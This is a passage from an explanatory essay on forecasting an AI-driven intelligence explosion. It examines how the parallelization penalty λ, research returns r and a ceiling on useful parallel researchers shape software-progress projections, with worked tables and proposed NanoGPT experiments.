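| 0.75 | 178 times | 4 | 5 days |
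| 0.4 | 16 times | 7.5 | 11 weeks |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 15 | 1 year |

At the old pace, ten doublings would have taken five years. They take one year even at the lowest λ, and less than a day at the highest. Most of this difference comes from the initial jump.

The top two rows are hard to believe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

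If r is below 1, a low λ instead makes later progress slow down less. At r = 0.75, each software doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last if λ is 1, but only 10 per cent longer if λ is 0.4, because for a given r, a low λ implies that ideas don't get harder to find as quickly.

### When AI loses more to parallel work than people did

The calculation above assumes that λ is the same for AI systems as it was for the people whose work produced the estimate of r. But copies of one model may duplicate more of each other's work than people do, or less if somebody divides the work well. Replacing people with AI shouldn't change β, because β describes how quickly the problems get harder. A different λ then changes r in proportion:

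r for AI = past r × (λ for AI / λ for people)

An example that Forethought published in March 2025 shows how much the parallelization penalty can matter. In it, one AI system writes a research paper every month, and software needs two papers for its first doubling in efficiency, three for its second, 4.5 for its third, and so on. Each doubling allows twice as many AI systems to run on the same chips. Without a penalty, twice as many systems write papers twice as fast, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, which implies infinite progress after eight months.

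This example assumes that twice as many AI systems write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. If they wrote only 1.5 times as many (λ = 0.58), every doubling would take two months and progress would never accelerate. At λ = 0.4, each doubling would take 14 per cent longer than the last.

The margin is even smaller with a more realistic estimate of r. Forethought's central estimate, after an allowance for fixed computing power, is 1.2. If that describes human researchers, progress stops accelerating if λ is more than 17 per cent lower for AI than for people. Only the ratio of the two values matters. For example, if λ is 0.6 for people, it must be above 0.5 for AI for progress to keep accelerating.

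### The values that forecasters use

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used a λ of 0.7 in his 2023 model of AI takeoff and has since used other values. The last column of the table shows what each value would imply if researchers were the only input.

| Forecast | λ | Effect of 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 0.7 | 126 times the pace |
| Forethought, March 2025 (example) | 1 | 1,000 times |
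| Forethought, August 2025 | 0.6 | 63 times |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 1.4 | about 16,000 times |

Setting λ to 1 is a simplification, and the March 2025 report says its graph of future progress ignores the stepping-on-toes effect. In the August report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a λ of 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value. They multiply it by a weight of 0.5 on labour, because experiments also need computing power. This gives a central value of 0.3 for the result, p, and they consider values between 0.15 and 0.6. When p is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 23 per cent faster.

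The forecast begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In the simplest calculation, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which together make progress 15 times as fast. The penalty for parallel work doesn't apply to the extra speed, because thinking faster doesn't add researchers who could get in each other's way.

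Forethought then simulates many futures by drawing random values for the initial jump, r, p and the distance to the physical limits of software. It estimates a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years do. The report doesn't show how the results change with p, which it describes as less important, but it does show this for each of the other three quantities.

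In the model, with central values for everything else, software efficiency doubles 28 times in the first year if p is 0.15, 26 times if p is 0.3, and 24 times if p is 0.6. A higher p slightly speeds up the early acceleration, but it also makes progress slow down faster once software gets close enough to its limits.

But this result comes partly from how the simulation treats λ. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial jump from a range of 2 to 32 times, based mainly on surveys of AI researchers, and draw p separately, so a low p doesn't reduce the jump. They also draw r separately from p, because their best evidence is about r. As a result, λ can affect only how fast progress speeds up or slows down after the jump, which matters little when r is close to 1.

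If λ did affect the jump, it would matter much more. In their simplest calculation, 30 copies running at 30 times the speed produce a 30-fold jump at λ = 1 but only an 8-fold jump at λ = 0.2. Halving the initial jump doubles the time everything afterwards takes in their model, so the explosion would take almost four times as long at λ = 0.2 as at λ = 1. If the company instead had 900 times as many researchers working at normal speed, the jump would be 30-fold at λ = 1 and 2-fold at λ = 0.2.

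Other sources of uncertainty have a larger effect on whether progress accelerates at all. AI progress becomes self-accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other parameters combined. This fits the algebra, since faster past progress directly raises the estimate of r.

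Forethought's estimate of r began at 1.4, based on computer vision data, and doubled to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Accounting for improvements made after the main training run raised it to 4. Forethought then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger systems to explore, and to 1.2 because improvements should get harder to find. Several of these adjustments are rough guesses, and any one of them could move r across the threshold.

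### Does doubling the researchers give 2.6 times the progress?

Chan and colleagues use a much higher λ than the others. Naam says their paper assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He is right, since the paper's supplement uses a λ of 1.40 (with a β of 1.01), and 2^1.4 is about 2.64. Davidson, one of the paper's co-authors, had used a λ of 0.6 a year earlier.

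But the paper's forecast starts at today's pace, with the training efficiency of AI software doubling every 4.5 months, and doesn't use this λ to calculate an initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that if an AI system as good as an expert needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. If these replaced 2,000 people, the workforce would grow 10,000-fold, and a λ of 1.4 would imply that progress became 400,000 times as fast.

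From there, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 31 per cent faster and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. By then the AI workforce would have grown about 360-fold. With λ at 1.4, this growth alone would make progress about 3,800 times as fast, but software would also have become about 380 times as hard to improve.

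If the estimate of r is right, the forecast is therefore less sensitive to λ than Naam's criticism might suggest. With r held at 1.39, a λ of 0.6 delays the tenfold acceleration to about three years, and a λ of 0.4 delays it to about four and a half. But with β held at 1.01, the acceleration disappears even at λ = 1, because r falls to 0.99. The paper's data constrain r much more tightly than β, so it is better to hold r fixed unless AI differs from people in how well it works in parallel.

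The value of 1.4 is an average of statistical estimates for three fields of AI research. These estimates, like the earlier ones for computer vision and reinforcement learning, can't separate λ from β, so they are weak evidence that λ is above 1. Exponents have mostly been below 1 for teams of AI agents and in the best data on human programmers.

Estimates of r may also be too high. Computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that counting only the authors in one field could bias r in either direction.

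A better defence of the number is that AI researchers may become more capable as well as more numerous. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency has about the same effect as doubling the number of copies twice. With a λ of 0.7, two doublings of copies would multiply progress by 2.64, the figure Naam objects to. But an exponent of 1.4 would then describe the effect of better software, and it would be wrong to apply it to additional copies of the same model.

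Naam extends the assumption to a billion agents, where a λ of 1.4 would make progress about four trillion times as fast. Chan and colleagues don't make that claim and warn that the equation may fail when research labour becomes extremely large.

A 2026 study by Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek covers hardware as well as software. It found that automating research in both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Better chips would run more AI researchers, so a lower λ for software wouldn't necessarily stop the acceleration. But factories take time to build, so progress that depended on new chips would be slower than progress from software alone.

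### Are a thousand researchers worth one working 16 times as fast?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has discussed these models with Davidson and objects to a constant λ of 0.4, which would make a thousand researchers worth only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast. It seems unlikely that a thousand people working for a year, on as many projects as they liked, would achieve no more than one person working alone for 16 years. Davidson's 0.6 makes them worth one researcher working 63 times as fast, which is easier to believe.

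The objection is much weaker if λ is 0.4 only for increases in a workforce that is already large. Going from a hundred researchers to a thousand would then be worth as much as making the original hundred work 2.5 times as fast. If λ were 0.8 up to a hundred researchers and 0.4 beyond that, a thousand would be worth one researcher working a hundred times as fast. Leading AI companies already employ thousands of researchers, so forecasts need the value of λ for large workforces, which comparisons with a single person do little to establish.

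Greenblatt has applied a penalty of λ = 0.4 to an automated company with 50 times as many workers, each thinking 50 times as fast. This is roughly the harshest penalty he has heard of, and he thinks it comes from studies of software engineering. At λ = 0.4, the extra workers are equivalent to slightly less than a fivefold increase in speed, while the faster thinking counts for the full factor of 50. A harsh parallelization penalty therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in research labour if AI researchers are also much faster than people.

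### More copies or faster ones

A company with a fixed number of chips may be able to choose between running many copies of an AI and running fewer at higher speed. The table shows three ways to get a thousand times as much thinking as one human researcher. Each entry is the speed at which a single researcher would make the same progress.

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Value at λ = 0.4 | Value at λ = 0.7 |
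|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Normal | 16 | 126 |
| 100 | 10 times normal | 63 | 251 |
| 10 | 100 times normal | 251 | 501 |

At λ = 0.4, a hundred copies running ten times as fast are worth about four times as much as a thousand slow ones. The lower λ is, the more a company gains by trading copies for speed. Companies can avoid part of the parallelization penalty this way, but chips and model design limit how fast a single copy can run, so they can't always make the trade at this rate.

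Thinking faster doesn't make a researcher's experiments run faster. Suppose researchers working at normal speed spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results. If they thought ten times as fast, they would finish each project in 55 per cent of the time and so complete only 1.8 times as many. If there were enough chips for everyone's experiments, the hundred fast copies would then be worth 11 at λ = 0.4, less than the 16 for a thousand slow ones. Fast copies are the better choice at λ = 0.4 only if waiting takes up less than about a third of a normal-speed researcher's time. At λ = 0.7, the limit is about a ninth.

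AI researchers could spend less time waiting by starting other projects, running smaller experiments or choosing experiments more carefully. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, said they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests people can adapt fairly well to fewer experiments, but it doesn't show that they could do without the long training runs that test whether an idea works at full scale.

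Forethought tested the effect of training time in a variant of its simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubled, training runs had to become half as long, which used up one doubling of software efficiency that could otherwise have improved the models. The chance of three years of progress happening in one year hardly changed. But the variant assumes that developers can keep using efficiency gains to shorten training runs, even when progress is many times as fast as today.

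### Speed can change whether progress accelerates

The analysis so far assumes that better software is used to run more copies. If it instead makes the same copies think faster, research labour grows in proportion to A without any parallelization penalty, which lowers the threshold for acceleration.

Greenblatt's rough estimates of recent progress in language models illustrate the difference. He thought that each year, research staff, adjusted for quality, had doubled, computing power had quadrupled, and software had become three to four times as efficient. He gave labour a weight of 0.6 and computing power 0.4. If software became 3.5 times as efficient each year, these estimates imply the following values for the returns to research on fixed hardware, where a value above 1 means that progress accelerates.

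| λ | If better software makes researchers faster | If better software runs more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.42 |

A harsher penalty makes acceleration more likely in the middle column and less likely in the last. If λ was low in the past, doubling the staff every year added little effective labour, so each unit of effective labour must have achieved more. Faster AI researchers would benefit from this without incurring the penalty, which would still apply to additional copies.

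λ affects the last column because this calculation applies the penalty only to labour, while computing power also contributed to past progress. In Forethought's equations the penalty applies to labour and computing power together, so λ has no effect on r when past growth determines it. There is little evidence for either assumption. If two teams repeat the same experiment, they waste both labour and chips, which favours Forethought's version. But time lost in meetings wastes only labour.

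In practice, better software would probably provide a mixture of speed, copies and ability. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, might provide a thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. Together, the copies and speed would be worth 63 times as much as the original researchers at λ = 0.4, and about 500 times as much at λ = 0.7. Most of the increase comes from additional copies, so the choice of λ still matters a lot, unless the gain in ability is much more important than the gains in copies and speed.

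Greenblatt had assumed that doubling software efficiency slightly more than doubles the amount of research labour. Davidson argued in their exchange that this underestimated the effect of ability, because evidence from small machine-learning experiments and from differences in productivity between people suggested that doubling efficiency was worth about two doublings of labour. Greenblatt came to think this was more likely. It would double every value in the table, so progress would accelerate in every case except when λ is 0.4 and better software only runs more copies. This change has a larger effect than reducing λ from 1 to 0.7.

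The evidence for it is indirect, and nobody knows whether differences in productivity between people are a good guide to differences between AI models. Forecasts can depend heavily on this question. For example, Forethought reports that AI 2027 estimates a speedup of about 5 times from AI that matches the best human programmers, and 417 times from AI that surpasses the best human researchers.

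## Can the number of useful parallel researchers grow without limit?

Most forecasts of AI takeoff keep λ the same however many researchers there are, which gives absurd results for very large workforces. Suppose a hundred engineers need five years to double the productivity of a robot factory. If λ is 1, the knowledge production function implies that 26 million engineers could do it in ten minutes. If λ is 0.5, the number needed rises to about 7 trillion, but there is still some number that would be enough. Trammell argues that the engineers would actually have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Even one round would take more than ten minutes.

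Forecasts of AI takeoff involve increases in the number of researchers far outside the range of past data. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI has fully automated AI research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold. If efficiency doubles every six months, that takes a little over three years. At its recent pace, human research effort would take more than 90 years to grow as much, which is long enough for people to develop better tools for working together. A λ estimated from slow growth may therefore be too high for a workforce that grows before its tools improve.

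### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell's solution is to add a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It is whatever lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of a production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real line. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents, such as Anthropic's, lets one project use more computing power at a time.

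The effective amount of research is then whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. If P is the amount it can absorb, the knowledge production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(−β)

If P is a million researchers, doubling from half a million to a million speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, as before. Doubling again to two million adds nothing until better tools raise P.

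Other models of AI takeoff have ceilings for different reasons. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the ceiling comes from tasks that only people can do. However much computing power there is, research capacity can't exceed the capacity of the human researchers alone divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, automating 90 per cent of tasks increases capacity at most 100-fold, and automating 99 per cent increases it at most 10,000-fold. Unlike Trammell's ceiling, this one disappears once AI can do every task.

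Forethought's simulation instead limits how efficient software can eventually become. It assumes that software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation. It doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once before software reaches that ceiling.

### How fast the ceiling has to rise

When AI does the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, so what happens next depends on how fast P grows. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

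- P rises at least as fast as research effort. The usual result then holds, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- P rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- P rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In the simple model, the middle case's comparison with technology works if we measure technology by the research effort needed to keep A growing at a constant rate, which rises as A^(1/r). If r is 2, a hundredfold improvement in software raises the required effort tenfold, so P must rise more than tenfold for progress to accelerate.

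Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so r is 2. A company has a million AI researchers, its tools can absorb four million, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month.

| How the ceiling rises | Doublings before it binds | Length of the tenth doubling | Length of the twentieth doubling | Time for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to A | It never binds | 6 days | 1 day | 6.1 months |
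| As A^0.75 | 8 | 7 days | 3 days | 6.7 months |
| As √A | 4 | 17 days | 17 days | 11.9 months |
| Not at all | 2 | 2.8 months | 16 months | 8.2 years |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. If the ceiling on useful researchers rises as A^0.75, it delays the twentieth doubling by less than three weeks. If the ceiling rises as √A, it roughly doubles the time needed for all twenty, and each doubling after the fourth takes as long as the one before. If the ceiling never rises, progress slows because the problems keep getting harder while the useful workforce stays at four million.

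In the √A row, the ceiling rises at exactly the rate needed for exponential growth, which may seem unlikely. But exponential growth also results if P rises by a fixed percentage a year, for example because P depends on factories or chips and software can't make those improve any faster. Technology then eventually grows at r times the growth rate of P, just as it would with a steadily growing human workforce. In the example, if the ceiling doubled every year, software would eventually become four times as efficient every year.

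Past growth is still informative in this model. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware doesn't accelerate, whether or not there is a ceiling. If r is above 1, as Forethought estimates, we also need to know how fast P can rise, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

### Why AI research may have a ceiling

Trammell shows that even in principle, no number of chips would make AI research perfectly parallel by letting a company run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, just storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and earlier results help them choose.

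Trammell names two limits on real AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, since each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each run. The second is the coordination of thought, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and build on each other's results. Finding ways to coordinate more researchers is itself a research problem, so it faces the same limits.

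Switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling sharply, but only once, because copies of a model need no training and can easily share what they know. Suppose the switch raised the initial ceiling in the example a hundredfold, from 4 million to 400 million researchers. The ceiling would then bind after about 17 doublings instead of 4 if it rose as √A, and after about 35 instead of 8 if it rose as A^0.75. This might postpone the problem until software was close to its physical limits. But if the tighter limit is the number of experiments that must run one after another, better coordination wouldn't raise the ceiling at all.

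In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering time instead of numbers. He defines the generation time as the time AI systems need to complete one round of self-improvement. He discusses an older example in which AI researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which implies infinite speed after four years. But this requires the generation time to fall towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

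If no doubling can take less than a month, twenty doublings take just over five years instead of just under four, and growth becomes exponential. It would still be extremely fast, because doubling every month makes chips about 4,000 times as fast each year. Ord warns that AI research could reach dangerous speeds even if it leveled off at ten times the human pace.

A minimum generation time doesn't by itself prevent acceleration, because each round could bring a larger improvement than the last. If software improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, growth would be faster than exponential even though every round took a month. Adding researchers is one way to get more from each round, but a ceiling like Trammell's would limit how much a company could gain this way.

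Neither argument rules out other sources of acceleration. Trammell notes that AI researchers may also become more intelligent and better at choosing experiments, so a fixed number could achieve more. If future agents could exchange internal states directly instead of writing messages, coordination might become much easier, leaving serial depth as the main limit. Even with a ceiling on research, the economy could still grow through robots that build more robots, which doesn't require new ideas.

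### Is a sharp ceiling necessary?

The strongest objection is that a gradual penalty can explain the same facts. In the numerical example, once a ceiling that rises as A^0.75 begins to bind, software improves exactly as it would with no ceiling and a λ of 0.375 instead of 0.5. An economist who saw only the rate of progress couldn't tell the two cases apart. But if the company suddenly doubled its computing power and used it to run twice as many researchers, progress would speed up by 30 per cent with a λ of 0.375 and not at all with a binding ceiling.

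The speed of progress can also level off gradually as researchers are added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which more AI labour always helps, but on a fixed stock of chips it can make progress at most about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power have equal weights in the formula, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a million times the labour makes it 24 times as fast. Somebody who measured only the first tenfold increase would find an exponent of 0.44 and, if they assumed it stayed constant, would predict that a million times the labour would make progress about 450 times as fast.

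That formula levels off because chips are scarce, but duplication and serial depth can produce a similar curve. When teams choose at random among a hundred open problems, λ falls gradually as the problems run out, and under Amdahl's law the speedup approaches its maximum gradually. Real research probably resembles these curves more than a sudden cutoff, since some projects can use more people than others. This is a good reason to replace Trammell's sharp ceiling with a smooth one, but not to keep λ constant, because the smooth curves also flatten as the workforce grows.

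Past research may never have come near the ceiling. Trammell thinks tools have usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more than the ceiling. If so, we can't use historical data to locate the ceiling, and the data provide no direct evidence that AI research will reach it soon. The ceiling might be a thousand or a million times higher than today's research effort.

Acceleration might end for other reasons first. Forethought's simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until r is zero at the physical limits. Starting from its central estimate of 1.2, r falls below 1 and acceleration stops after a sixth of the possible doublings. If software can improve by a factor of 10^10, or about 33 doublings, that happens after five or six doublings. By then, a ceiling that rose as A^0.75 would not yet have had any effect in the numerical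 example.

By contrast, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which progress becomes infinite within six years, assuming full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere. A ceiling on parallel research would matter little to this result if the ceiling rose fast enough, but automating a task doesn't guarantee that a million agents can work on it at once.

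### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. His example problem is making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. Every population would start from the same program, so A would be the same for all. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder.

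The period must be short, because ideas get harder to find over time and this will affect the comparison. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 2 and a single agent initially improves training efficiency by 1 per cent a day.

| Agents | Improvement after one day | Improvement after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 73% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 358% |

After one day, the hundred agents have made 9.6 times as much progress as the single agent, which gives a λ of 0.49, very close to the true value. After 100 days they have made only 4.9 times as much, which would suggest a λ of 0.34. The second estimate is lower because the larger group has reached harder problems. Researchers could estimate β by following a single agent over the 100 days. Its pace falls to a third of what it was while efficiency rises by a factor of 1.73, which gives a β of 2.

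If the ceiling binds, λ would fall to about zero beyond some number of agents. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with better coordination software, as Trammell suggests, and with a more advanced starting program. If the most useful number of agents rose from 100 to 400 when the program became ten times as efficient, P would be rising roughly as A^0.6. The recent experiments with agent teams give some evidence of how progress depends on the number of agents, but they don't show how quickly the ceiling rises as AI research advances.

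Experiments with NanoGPT would probably make AI research look easier to parallelize than it is at the largest scale. A small model trains quickly, so agents can learn from one experiment before planning the next, whereas training a leading model takes months. Researchers could partly correct for this by delaying each experiment's result and measuring how much worse the larger populations of agents do.

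The history of improvements to NanoGPT could provide further evidence without any new runs. Researchers could remove or reorder past improvements to test which work on their own. Ten teams could have found ten improvements at the same time if each works on its own, but they would have had little advantage over one team if each works only after the previous one.
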